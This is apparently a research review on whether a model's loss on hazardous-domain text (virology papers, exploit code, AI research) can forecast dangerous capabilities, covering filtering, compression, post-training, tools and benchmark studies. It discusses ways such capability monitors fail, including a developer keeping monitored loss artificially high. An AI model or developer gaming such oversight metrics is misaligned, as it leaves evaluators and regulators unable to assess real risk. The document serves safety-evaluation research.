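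The 0.81 may be a little too high. Each fit used a random 60 per cent of the models, about 11, but the team then ranked all 18. Strong models tend to do well on every benchmark, so a flexible formula with 80 inputs could partly learn which of the 11 were strong from their results on the other tests. Patel and colleagues report similar trends when they fitted the formula on fewer models. A cleaner test would rank only models not used in the fitting.

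The approach would be awkward to use for hazardous abilities because it requires worked solutions to hazardous tasks, which are more dangerous to possess than questions about the same subject.

### What an average hides

In a technical document, a small number of tokens carry most of the content. Take a passage of 1,000 tokens in which 50 are names and quantities that only someone who understood the subject could predict. Here are the losses of two invented models, in nats per token:

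| | 950 ordinary tokens | 50 critical tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 4.00 | 0.675 |
| Model B | 0.58 | 2.48 | 0.675 |

Model B gives the critical tokens about 4.6 times the probability that model A does, although their average losses are identical. Model B is better at the subject matter and model A is better at grammar and formatting, but an evaluator who saw only the average would rate them equal.

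The single measure that Patel and colleagues selected most often, in 32 per cent of their trials, was the share of tokens that the model ranked first, with more weight on rare tokens. Their explanation is that almost every model predicts punctuation and common words well, so models differ on things like variable names, technical terms and key numbers. Their weighting formula makes this explanation less certain, because each token's weight is 1 minus its frequency. If frequency means a token's share of the text, even a word that made up 5 per cent of all tokens would have a weight of 0.95, and the measure would hardly differ from a plain count.

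Another explanation is that confident mistakes raise loss sharply. A token to which the model gave a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 nats to the total loss, as much as 20 tokens with a probability of one half. If we instead count how often the model's top prediction is correct, that token is only one miss. Post-training tends to make models more certain of their predictions, so a few tokens where the expert's phrasing differs from the model's could add a lot to its loss but would show little about its ability. If this is right, the problem comes from the loss formula as well as from averaging, and counting correct predictions may be enough to fix it for post-trained models.

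No weighting scheme has worked in every setting. In a separate experiment, Patel and colleagues used very small models to rank 25 training sets by how well a larger model trained on each would perform. The best measure gave more weight to *common* tokens and ordered more than 85 per cent of the pairs of training sets correctly, with about a hundred-thousandth of the computation needed to train the larger model. Such small models have probably begun to learn only common tokens, so the most informative tokens may change as models grow.

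Weighting tokens also can't replace choosing the right text. Sun and colleagues tried an existing method that learns which tokens of ordinary validation text matter for a test. They trained three models with different architectures and data mixtures and learned the weights from two of them. The weighted loss did not track test scores across all three models, and loss on the SuperValid text tracked them better.

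### Forecasting later scores from early checkpoints

All the correlations so far relate loss to ability measured at the same time, but a warning has to come before the ability does. Two recent studies used measurements from early in training to predict later scores.

Patel and colleagues fitted curves to published checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and used them to forecast its accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at 1.4 million steps. The typical error averaged 5.9 points for forecasts from web-text loss and 5.5 points for forecasts from the number of steps alone, so general loss was no more informative than the length of training. Forecasts from the measures based on expert solutions missed by 2.4 points on average.

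The results behind that average were mixed. The expert measures gave the best forecast on five of the ten tests, general loss on three, and the number of steps on two. The forecast from general loss was almost exact for ARC-Easy. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the expert measure's forecast was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast from steps was almost perfect. The experiment also covered only one model, and accuracy on most of these tests was probably already rising during the first 80,000 steps.

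In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's accuracy on 66 tests from the first 20 per cent of its training run. They trained the network on 144 runs of models with between 90 million and 1 billion parameters. Its average error was 1.99 points. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve from average loss to accuracy, had an average error of 3.56 points, even though they gave it the true future loss.

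They also trained versions of the network with different inputs to find out where the improvement came from. A version given only past test scores achieved about 90 per cent of it. Adding the average loss to the past scores didn't help. Adding the individual probabilities of 256,000 tokens of web text supplied the remaining 10 per cent, or about 0.16 points. So the individual probabilities contain information that the average loses, but not much for these tests.

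The small error is less encouraging for hazardous abilities than it seems, because most of the network's accuracy came from extending scores that were already changing. Before a hazardous ability appears, past scores are all zero or at the level of guessing. Every version of the network received past scores, so the experiment doesn't show what token probabilities could forecast without them. Hu and colleagues also used general web text. Nobody seems to have tried the same network with text from the subject of the test, where individual token probabilities should be more informative.

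### Compressed models

Loss can also stop tracking ability after training has finished. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, for example by storing its parameters with fewer bits (quantization) or setting many of them to zero (pruning). Perplexity on Wikipedia text is a common check that the model still works, since it needs no test questions.

Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways and scored each version on ten financial tasks. Perplexity ranked the six versions in the same order as their average drop in accuracy on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence about a company is positive, but not on questions that required calculations from financial reports. A version quantized with GPTQ had lower perplexity than one quantized with AWQ but did worse on the calculation tasks. Pruning lowered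 accuracy on those tasks by more than 40 points, and one pruned version lost most of its calculation ability while keeping much of its classification ability.

The outputs suggest one reason why loss can miss a drop in task success. The original model hit the 2,048-token limit on fewer than 4 per cent of the questions, while the most damaged version hit it on about 45 per cent, usually because it repeated itself or lost track of what it was doing. Loss doesn't measure this well, because the model is given the correct preceding text at every step and never has to continue from its own mistakes.

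In *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, Xu (2026) found similar variation in Qwen3 and Gemma3 models compressed by replacing their large tables of parameters with simpler approximations. The correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from 0.77 on HellaSwag to 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Xu attributes the range partly to how the tests are scored. HellaSwag is scored by comparing the probabilities of whole sentence endings, which is close to what perplexity measures, while a BoolQ answer depends on a single token. Hazardous tasks involve long sequences of actions, so they resemble neither test.

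These failures are mostly in the safer direction for early warning, because the compressed models are less capable than their loss suggests. They matter more as evidence about what loss measures. The compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B all came from the same original model, so differences in training data can't explain why perplexity predicted one kind of task and not the other. Both studies measured perplexity only on general text. Loss on financial reports might have revealed the collapse in calculation, or it might have missed it for the same reason.

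## What has been measured in biology, cyber and AI research

Nobody seems to have published a study that measures several models' loss on virology papers, exploit code or AI research and checks whether it predicts success on hazardous tasks better than general loss does. Some researchers have tested hazardous knowledge in models whose training data they controlled, but did not report loss on the hazardous text. Others have measured loss on a harmless subject removed from training. In cyber and AI research, there are many tests of ability but almost no loss measurements to compare them with.

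### Models trained without the dangerous text

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the closest controlled experiment. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats removed. The models had the same architecture and tokenizer, and each trained on 550 billion tokens, so the only planned difference was the data.

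The team used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from the hazardous-biology papers in the WMDP collection, then flagged any document containing two or more of those terms. The strict filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. A less strict filter passed the flagged documents to a trained classifier and kept those classified as harmless.

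The outcome measure was the biology part of the WMDP test, on which always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46 per cent of the questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two cleaned-up versions. One leaves out questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. The other, a fill-in version, never shows the options together. It takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length, as the model's choice. Guessing scores about 25 per cent on either version. The table gives the results in percentages, with four tests of general ability below them. LAMBADA tests prediction of the last word of a passage, and PIQA tests everyday physical common sense.

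| | No filter | Strict filter throughout | Strict filter, gentler at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, fill-in | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |
| Average of the four general tests | 56.0 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The strict filter removed about two thirds of the model's margin over guessing on hazardous biology but lowered its general average by only half a point. In the last column, the general average went up, almost entirely because of LAMBADA, so someone who predicted hazardous knowledge from general ability would have rated that model slightly more dangerous than the unfiltered one. This is the clearest demonstration so far that general measures can fail to show a difference in a hazardous domain when the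 training mixture changes.

The main results are all test scores and don't include loss on the removed text, so they don't show that domain loss would have caught the difference. The fill-in test comes closest to measuring domain loss, because it compares the model's losses on the possible answers. It was also more sensitive than the multiple-choice test. The filtered models fell to about chance on the fill-in test but stayed 9 or 10 points above chance on multiple choice, where a model can still use tricks to eliminate options.

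Outside researchers could measure the missing losses, because O'Brien and colleagues released 18 versions of their models and anyone who registers as a researcher can download the WMDP papers. However, the four filtered versions in the full comparison differ by only about 1 point in average hazardous score, so the comparison is effectively between one filtered group and one unfiltered model. This could show whether domain loss changes with filtering, but not how closely it tracks the score. Another version, whose filter removed less than 1 per cent of pretraining documents, might fall between the two. The WMDP papers would make better test text than the documents the filter removed. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, only 44 per cent of the documents that the word list flagged were about the hazardous topics, so loss on the removed text would mostly reflect other topics.

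A warning system has to detect the opposite change, in which a model gains hazardous knowledge, and the same project also includes an example of that. For the final 50 billion tokens of training, O'Brien and colleagues raised the share of academic text to about 30 per cent, partly to improve the unfiltered model's score on hazardous biology. They released checkpoints from before and after this phase. Measuring loss on the WMDP papers at both checkpoints would show how much a realistic increase in academic text changes domain loss, and whether general loss changes with it.

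Measures of stored knowledge can miss what a model can do with information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous-biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered ones. A filtered model would presumably have a high loss on virology papers, but it could still help a user who already had the right paper understand it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such help may add little, because a person who can find the paper can also read it. However, a novice might find the paper and not understand it.

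### Loss on a subject removed from training

Rathi and Radford (2026) published domain-specific losses in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it from the training data while keeping biology.

Their loss measurements are close to what an evaluator of hazardous text would need. They used medical articles as the domain text, biology articles as a close control, and papers from other fields as a general control. They used a language model to remove off-topic documents from each set, then removed individual tokens unrelated to the subject so that less of the medical loss came from stock phrases. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

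They compared removing whole medical documents, as O'Brien and colleagues had done with biology, with filtering only the medical tokens inside each document. They either replaced those tokens with a placeholder or left them in view without training the model to predict them. For the largest models, removing whole documents raised medical loss to that of an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. Replacing the tokens raised it to that of an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation.

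The second figure probably depends on extending the fitted line beyond the models in the study. Training data grew roughly in proportion to model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the size. The largest model therefore took about 870 times the computation of the smallest. A model with one seven-thousandth of the largest model's computation would have only about 21 million parameters, well below the smallest model in the study. Even so, the effect was very large, and it grew with model size.

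The effect of filtering grew with model size, which matters for early warning because a small pilot would understate it. As computation increased, medical loss fell more slowly in the filtered models than in the unfiltered ones. The same problem applies to the models trained with and without code that Hamidieh and colleagues compared.

Rathi and Radford found that loss separated filtered from unfiltered models at every size, including smaller sizes where even the unfiltered models were too weak for medical exam scores to show any effect of filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, the exams began to show the effect, and the filtered models scored around chance on two of them. On open-ended health questions, the models with token filtering gave correct answers at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. The filtered and unfiltered models differed little on general questions.

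A gap in medical loss among small models preceded a gap in medical ability among larger ones, which is the best available sign that domain loss can move before task success does. But the comparison was crude, between models trained on medical data and models trained on almost none. A developer would more often need to distinguish a model with a normal amount of virology in its data from one with two or three times as much. The study also gave exams only to its 1.8-billion-parameter models, so there are too few points to fit a curve from loss to score. Where a comparison was possible, the order was consistent. The models with token filtering had the highest medical loss and did worst on most of the medical tests, the model with document filtering came next, and the unfiltered model did best.

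Rathi and Radford call loss a "somewhat 'privileged'" metric for the version of their intervention that stops training the model to predict medical tokens, because it acts directly on loss. A model could have a high loss on medical words and still learn something about medicine from reading them as context. Similarly, if a developer knew that regulators were watching loss on virology text and trained the model in a way that kept that loss high, the loss would no longer be independent evidence about the model's ability.

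### Loss on viral genomes

There is one setting in which researchers have measured loss on hazardous material alongside related tasks, but the material is genetic code. Evo 2 is a model that predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence in the way that a language model predicts the next token. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, as a precaution against misuse. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how much this precaution achieved. Their framework, BioRiskEval, has three measures:

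- Sequence modelling is the model's perplexity on about 10.2 million genetic sequences from viruses that infect people. This is domain loss in the sense used so far.
- Mutation-effect prediction uses laboratory measurements of 156,178 mutated versions of viral proteins. The score is the Spearman correlation between the model's ranking of the versions and the measured ranking.
- Virulence prediction uses 369 influenza A strains for which other researchers had measured the lethal dose in mice. The score is the ordinary correlation between predicted and measured doses.

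Wei and colleagues ranked mutations by adding up the log probabilities that the model gave to each letter of a mutated sequence. This total is the loss multiplied by the sequence length, with the sign reversed, so the mutation measure is also built from loss. Average perplexity measures how well the model predicts viral sequences as a whole, but ranking mutations depends on small differences in loss between nearly identical versions of one protein. A model could therefore have fairly good average perplexity and still rank mutations badly.

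The team measured the original Evo 2, then measured it again at several points while training it further on viral sequences. Perplexity on those sequences fell over the resulting series of models. Comparing the models shows whether the other two measures improved as perplexity, and therefore domain loss, fell.

For mutations, whether loss tracks ability depends on how one extracts the prediction. When Wei and colleagues used the model's own probabilities, the average correlation rose steadily from 0.03 to 0.16 as further training lowered the loss. The final result was close to that of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers hadn't excluded these viruses from its training data. But when the team fitted a simple formula to the model's internal activations, a technique called linear probing, the original model already reached 0.16 despite its high perplexity, and further training hardly changed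 the result.

Wei and colleagues fitted a formula to the original model's activations, and it predicted lethal doses with a correlation of up to 0.46. Further training sharply lowered the model's perplexity on influenza sequences but improved the best correlation by only about 5 per cent. They conclude that perplexity "may not be a suitable proxy for latent virulence encoding".

The team applied the same probing method to an ordinary Llama language model with no training on genetic sequences, and their figures imply that it reached correlations of about 0.26 on virulence and 0.10 on mutations. Some of the signal may therefore come from simple resemblance between sequences, not from anything specific that Evo 2 learned about viruses. The higher mutation score of 0.16 corresponds to less than 3 per cent of the variation in rank. In a later summary, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation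 Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson call the model's predictions too modest and unreliable for easy weaponisation and note that the virulence data covers only one kind of virus.

These results come from one genome model, and it would be a mistake to apply the numbers to language models. The qualitative result still weakens the case for treating a high domain loss as reassuring. Evo 2 had modest knowledge of virulence despite its high loss on viral sequences, and lowering the loss added almost nothing to that knowledge. An evaluator who cleared the model because of its high loss would have missed what it already knew.

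### From virology questions to laboratory work

The most widely used measure of practical virology in language models is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed with the Center for AI Safety. Many of its 322 questions are about why an experiment failed and what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that it wanted such a test because laboratory success often depends on practical experience and on tacit knowledge that is hard to find. The questions, some of which include images, cover methods with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as isolating and growing viruses, and leave out overtly hazardous material.

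When the test launched in 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent and did better than 94 per cent of the experts on the questions each had answered. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0 per cent and outperformed every expert who had taken the test, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done. Some later results use a revised test and aren't directly comparable. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) refers to 107 text-only questions from a version released in July 2026, with an expert reference score of 21.1 per cent.

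This is a natural outcome measure for domain loss to predict. The scores are already public on a SecureBio dashboard, which covers models from nine companies over more than three years. The missing data is each model's loss on a set of virology papers. In practice, the companies would have to measure it themselves, because most of the strongest models are closed and their developers rarely give outsiders the probability of every token in a text the outsider chose. The companies would also have to use the base models, which they rarely release.

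Refusals make it harder to interpret the test scores that loss would have to predict. On SecureBio's test about especially dangerous pathogens, Opus 4, an earlier model, refused more than 90 per cent of the questions. Counting refusals as wrong would make the model look ignorant, and leaving them out would mean judging it on the few questions it answered. Loss avoids this problem because a base model doesn't refuse to predict the next token. If post-training has taught a knowledgeable model to refuse, a low loss and a low test score can both be accurate.

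The agentic tests, in which a model acts over several steps, show a different kind of mismatch. In one set, models design DNA fragments on a computer and write code for a laboratory robot. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint did better than the median human expert and reasoned well about the biology, but it sometimes lost marks through simple errors such as wrong indentation in a script. Loss on virology papers can't predict such errors. SecureBio's earlier report on the same tasks, *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, reports that models did best on well-documented tasks that were mostly code, and were closer to the human experts on tasks that needed biological creativity. If that pattern is general, loss on published text should predict performance better on the documented tasks than on the creative ones.

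None of these scores shows that a model helps people do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested this directly in a randomized trial published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on part of the process of producing a virus. One group had language models and the other had only the internet. On the main endpoint, 5.2 per cent of the language-model group completed the core tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group.

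These percentages correspond to about 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so the trial offers no evidence that the models helped with the whole process. It also can't rule out a substantial benefit, because a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the success rate only about three times in ten. The models were from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of the stronger 2026 models seems to have appeared.

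The trial's low numbers are a smaller problem for domain loss than the difficulty of repeating such a trial for many models. Predicting a test score from loss requires many models with both measurements. Running the Virology Capabilities Test on another model costs relatively little, but each point on a curve from loss to laboratory success would need its own trial with over a hundred people. Loss could therefore realistically be calibrated only against question-based tests. By the time of the trial, models already outperformed most experts on those tests, while novices with models did no better at the bench than novices without them. If domain loss reached the level associated with expert performance on the virology test, that would be evidence of troubleshooting knowledge, and linking that knowledge to real harm would need a separate argument.

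### Knowledge and practice in cyber

In cyber, a test can run the attack itself on a computer, so outcome measures can come much closer to the hazard. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses network ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long, multi-step attack. Ideally, held-out loss on exploit code would predict how far a model gets in such a range, but no published study seems to have compared the two. Huang and colleagues' coding results concern ordinary programming.

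Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the nearest comparison, between knowledge of attacks and the ability to carry them out. Before releasing a coding model called CWM, Meta tested it and three other open models on four kinds of cyber task:

- the cyber questions from WMDP, which are multiple choice and test knowledge;
- Cybench, 40 problems from past hacking competitions, in which a model has to break a program or a code to find a hidden answer;
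- ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a training site, where the model received hints, and also the result of any step that it failed;
- 12 private challenges that required a working exploit for a program.

Each model had ten attempts at each practical task, and Meta counted a success in any of them.

| Model | Knowledge questions right (%) | Competition problems solved (of 40) | Steps completed on practice machines (%) | Exploits (of 12) |
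|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5 | 7 | 54.2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0 | 10 | 53.7 | 2 |
| CWM | 63.6 | 10 | 41.0 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4 | 11 | 41.9 | 2 |

Llama 4 Maverick ranked first on knowledge and gpt-oss-120b ranked last, but the order was reversed on the competition problems, apart from a tie in the middle. On the practice machines, where the models had hints, the two models with the most knowledge also completed the most steps. One possible explanation is that knowledge helps a model carry out a step it has been told to take, while competition problems mainly test whether it can find the steps and recover from mistakes.

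With four models, this result could easily be chance. Luck could account for the difference between 7 and 11 problems out of 40, and the confidence intervals of the top two knowledge scores overlap. Some of gpt-oss-120b's answers also gave general advice instead of attempting the attack, which could be a mild form of refusal, so its score of 11 may understate its ability. The comparison models date from 2025, and their low practical scores don't show what current models can do. Still, loss on write-ups of attacks is closer to the knowledge questions than to the competition problems, and these results give no reason to think it would rank models correctly on the competition problems.

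The Hack The Box results also suggest that partial credit, which doesn't depend on general loss, could compete with domain loss as an early sign. None of the four models took over a machine, so a pass-fail score would have been zero for all of them, yet they completed between 41 and 54 per cent of the steps. Like loss, partial credit can show progress while the final score is still zero, and it measures the hazardous task rather than text about it. It takes more work to collect, because someone has to build the environment and divide each attack into steps, but the institute's ranges already have this structure. Domain loss would be worth adding only if it gave a warning earlier than partial credit does or took much less work to collect.

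Meta used fairly simple tools, limited each attempt to 15 minutes, and did not include a realistic company network with people defending it. A cyber range is more realistic in these respects, and each adds something that loss on exploit text can't measure. Loss should therefore become a weaker predictor as the tests become more realistic. A strong correlation between exploit loss and scores on knowledge questions would show little about realistic attacks, which matter most.

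### AI research

Loss data are scarcest for AI research, though several tests could serve as the outcome that loss would be used to predict. RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, compares models with human experts on the same research-engineering tasks. OpenAI's MLE-bench tests models on past data-science competitions, and its PaperBench tests whether they can reproduce published AI papers without the original code. All three require a model to write code, run experiments, read the results and decide what to try next, usually over hours.

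Nobody seems to have published loss on AI papers or research code alongside scores on any of these benchmarks. The nearest result is from Huang and colleagues, who found a link between loss on Python and scores on a data-science benchmark. That benchmark tests skills related to those in MLE-bench, but it consists of short coding problems, with no experiments to run and no results to interpret.

Domain loss may add less here than in virology, because code and technical writing about machine learning make up more of most training mixtures than virology does, so general validation loss already reflects some of the improvement. Developers also work hard on coding and reasoning in post-training, and loss on the base model can't reflect the effect of that work. But AI developers are unusually well placed to test the idea, because they have the base models, the private research code, and detailed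 records of how well each model does on their own engineering work. They could also draw domain text from their own failed experiments. A company could score its last several base models on that text in an afternoon and compare the results with how much research work each finished model went on to do.

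## Abilities that loss on text does not register

A model can become more dangerous while its loss on virology papers or exploit code stays the same or rises. Post-training can change the probabilities the model assigns to text. Reinforcement learning can teach it to solve long problems that no document records. Tools can supply knowledge it lacks, and longer reasoning or better software around the model can raise its success rate without changing its weights.

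### Post-training and the text a model expects

Huang and colleagues gave two reasons for measuring loss only on base models. The first was that later training consists of queries and responses, so a fine-tuned model no longer predicts arbitrary text. This reason still holds. They also cited a common belief that models gain their abilities in pretraining and keep them roughly fixed afterwards, but they were writing in early 2024, before reinforcement learning for reasoning became a standard part of post-training.

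The clearest measurement of the change in loss comes from *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024), which scored several models on the same Wikipedia text while testing a way to turn token predictions into character predictions. Llama-3.1-8B had a loss of 0.66 bits per byte. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of R1, a stronger DeepSeek model, had a loss of 0.93. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained the sister models based on Qwen on about 800,000 worked solutions, with no direct reinforcement learning.

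An evaluator using loss alone would rank the distilled model below Llama-3.2-1B, which is about an eighth of its size and had a loss of 0.76. The text was only 4,000 bytes (roughly 650 words), but the confidence intervals for the two larger models don't overlap. Vieira and colleagues didn't test reasoning, so their result shows only that loss rose in a model whose extra training was meant to improve its reasoning.

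Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found the same direction of change under controlled conditions in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. Fine-tuning models of 30 million parameters on mathematics, code and question answering raised their perplexity on web text, and higher learning rates, which make each adjustment to the model larger, raised it more. A shift in style probably explains part of such rises. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared models' writing with human writing and found the closest match in a base version of Llama 3.1. An instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 failed completely on some texts, giving them all nearly the same style. A model that has learned to write like an assistant assigns a virology paper a lower probability than it did before, regardless of what it knows about viruses.

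The size of the disturbance depends on the training settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a new task with two combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples used for each weight update). Both raised the score on the new task from 41 per cent to 66 or 67. The average on six other tests fell from 65.0 to 63.5 with one combination and to 54.3 with the other. If loss on documents behaves like those test scores, two developers could give the same model the same new skill and measure quite different losses.

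Reinforcement learning seems to disturb a model's existing abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that it matched supervised fine-tuning on new tasks while causing less forgetting. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied both methods to checkpoints from partway through pretraining and tested the resulting models on six benchmarks outside mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged. These results don't measure loss on documents, but they suggest that reinforcement learning could make a model much better at one kind of problem without moving its domain loss in either direction, so an alarm based on that loss would not detect the improvement.

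### Skills that come from trial and reward

Documents mostly leave out failed attempts, whereas a model in reinforcement learning makes many of its own and learns from the results.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this in chess, where they could check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games, without commentary. They then trained the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding the model only if every move in its solution was right. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move with a probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong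 moves.

Loss on held-out games is a poor measure of a model's skill at finding the best move, because it depends on how well the model predicts the moves people played. Most players would miss the best move in a hard puzzle, so a model that learns to find such moves might predict human games slightly worse. The same could be true of exploit code if the model learned to find flaws that the people who wrote the held-out documents had missed.

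Researchers disagree about how much of the gain from reinforcement learning is new ability. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, reviews evidence on both sides. Yue and colleagues found that a base model, given enough attempts, often reaches the same correct solutions as the version trained with reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions separately, withheld the combination, and found that reinforcement learning could teach it. Qu argues that the outcome depends on whether the base model has the separate skills and whether it ever produces a complete solution unaided. In Qu's tests on synthetic tasks with three small models, some models could carry out every step reliably but failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of supervised training on complete solutions was enough to make reinforcement learning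 work.

Early warning would be difficult for a model that knows every step of an attack but almost never links them. Its domain loss might fall as it learns the steps, long before its success rate jumps. The jump would come from later training that need not contain any new text on the subject, and the loss would not show when it happened.

Loss can rise even on correct solutions. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) tracked the perplexity of solutions that a base model had written before reinforcement learning. As training went on, the model found those solutions less and less likely, whether they were right or wrong. A small example shows how this can happen while success improves. Suppose a problem has four good solutions and the base model gives each a probability of 10 per cent, so it succeeds 40 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it gives one solution 85 per cent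 and the others 1 per cent each:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 40% | 88% |
| Surprise on the favoured solution (bits) | 3.32 | 0.23 |
| Surprise on each of the other three (bits) | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| Average surprise over the four solutions (bits) | 3.32 | 5.04 |

The model is more than twice as likely to succeed, but its average loss on correct solutions is about 50% higher. This may partly explain why loss on expert solutions ranked reasoning models so poorly in the tests by Patel and colleagues.

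OpenAI's models suggest how much post-training can do at full scale. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) estimates that GPT-5 likely took less training compute than its predecessor because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5 was still clearly stronger than GPT-4.5 on standard coding and science tests. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 also used less pretraining compute, and quotes Epoch analyst Josh You, who believes that OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

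Under an ordinary scaling law, the base model behind GPT-5 would have the higher loss, and ranking the two models by loss would put them in the wrong order. However, nobody outside OpenAI knows either model's loss, and better data or training methods could have made up for GPT-5's smaller amount of compute. The case is good evidence that compute has become a weaker predictor of ability, but only indirect evidence about loss.

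### Tools, retries and time to think

A search tool can supply a fact the model lacks. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 per cent to the correct value in a technical passage, a surprise of 6.6 bits. If a search returns a page containing the value, the probability might rise to 95 per cent and the surprise fall to 0.07 bits. An evaluator who measures loss without search records 6.6 bits whether or not the model can search when it is used. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered hazardous-biology questions well once the relevant abstract was in the prompt.

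An evaluator could adapt the loss measurement to cover some of these abilities by having the model predict a virology paper twice, once alone and once with a related paper in its context. The fall in loss would show how much the model can draw from supplied text. This test would not measure how well the model chooses what to search for or uses tools that run code.

Agent software is the program that passes a model's output to its tools, returns the results and decides when to stop. It can raise success simply by letting the model notice a failed step and try again. Take the earlier example of a task with twenty steps, and let the software allow one retry of each:

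| Chance of success per step | With one retry | Whole task, no retries | Whole task, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.08% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 12% | 82% |

The table assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first and that the software always detects a failure. Both assumptions are optimistic, so the table overstates how much retries help, but they do help, and each model's loss is the same in every column. Retries may make the weaker model useful to an attacker when it would otherwise be harmless.

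Running the whole task many times has a similar effect. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, analyse best-of-N sampling, in which the model gives N answers and the user keeps the best. If each answer is right with probability p, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If a model has a 2 per cent chance of answering correctly on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer is 64 per cent in 50 attempts and 87 per cent in 100. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) looks for good answers among a base model's samples without further training. It hypothesises that correct answers tend to come from samples in which the model's uncertainty lasts into its later layers.

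The benefit of extra attempts depends on how easily someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Software can check in seconds whether an exploit works. A proposed change to a code base for AI research can take hours of computing to check. In virology, the check is often a laboratory experiment that takes days and a trained person. Extra attempts should therefore help most in cyber and least in virology, and so should reinforcement learning, which needs a reward that can be computed thousands of times. Base-model loss probably misses the least capability in virology, although reasoning skills from other subjects could carry over.

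These gains can also come long after the evaluation, because anyone with access to a model's weights can build better software around it without changing the loss the developer measured.

### Lower loss without greater ability

Loss can also fall when a model has gained nothing useful. Suppose reused methods paragraphs, reference lists and standard declarations make up 10 per cent of a set of virology papers. A new model has seen so much of this wording in training that its loss on those passages is 0.10 bits per character, down from 0.60 for the previous model, while its loss on everything else is unchanged. Loss on the whole set then falls by 0.05 bits per character. That is about 70 per cent of the improvement on Python between the smallest and largest versions of Llama-1, so an evaluator could easily mistake it for real progress. Searching the training data for overlap would catch exact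 copies but not a journal's house style, its way of numbering figures or its fixed order of headings.

An evaluator could find much of the effect by scoring the reference lists and declarations separately from the science. They could also have a language model rewrite the passages in a plain style and measure the loss again. An improvement should mostly disappear after the rewrite if it came from formatting rather than knowledge.

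*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) finds that learning a style can do harm. It analyses a linear classifier that learns from demonstrations and outputs a single token. Fitting the demonstrations' style can shift the boundary between categories and make the classifier wrong on inputs it previously got right, even when every demonstration is correct. This shows that the effect is possible, but not how large it is in a language model.

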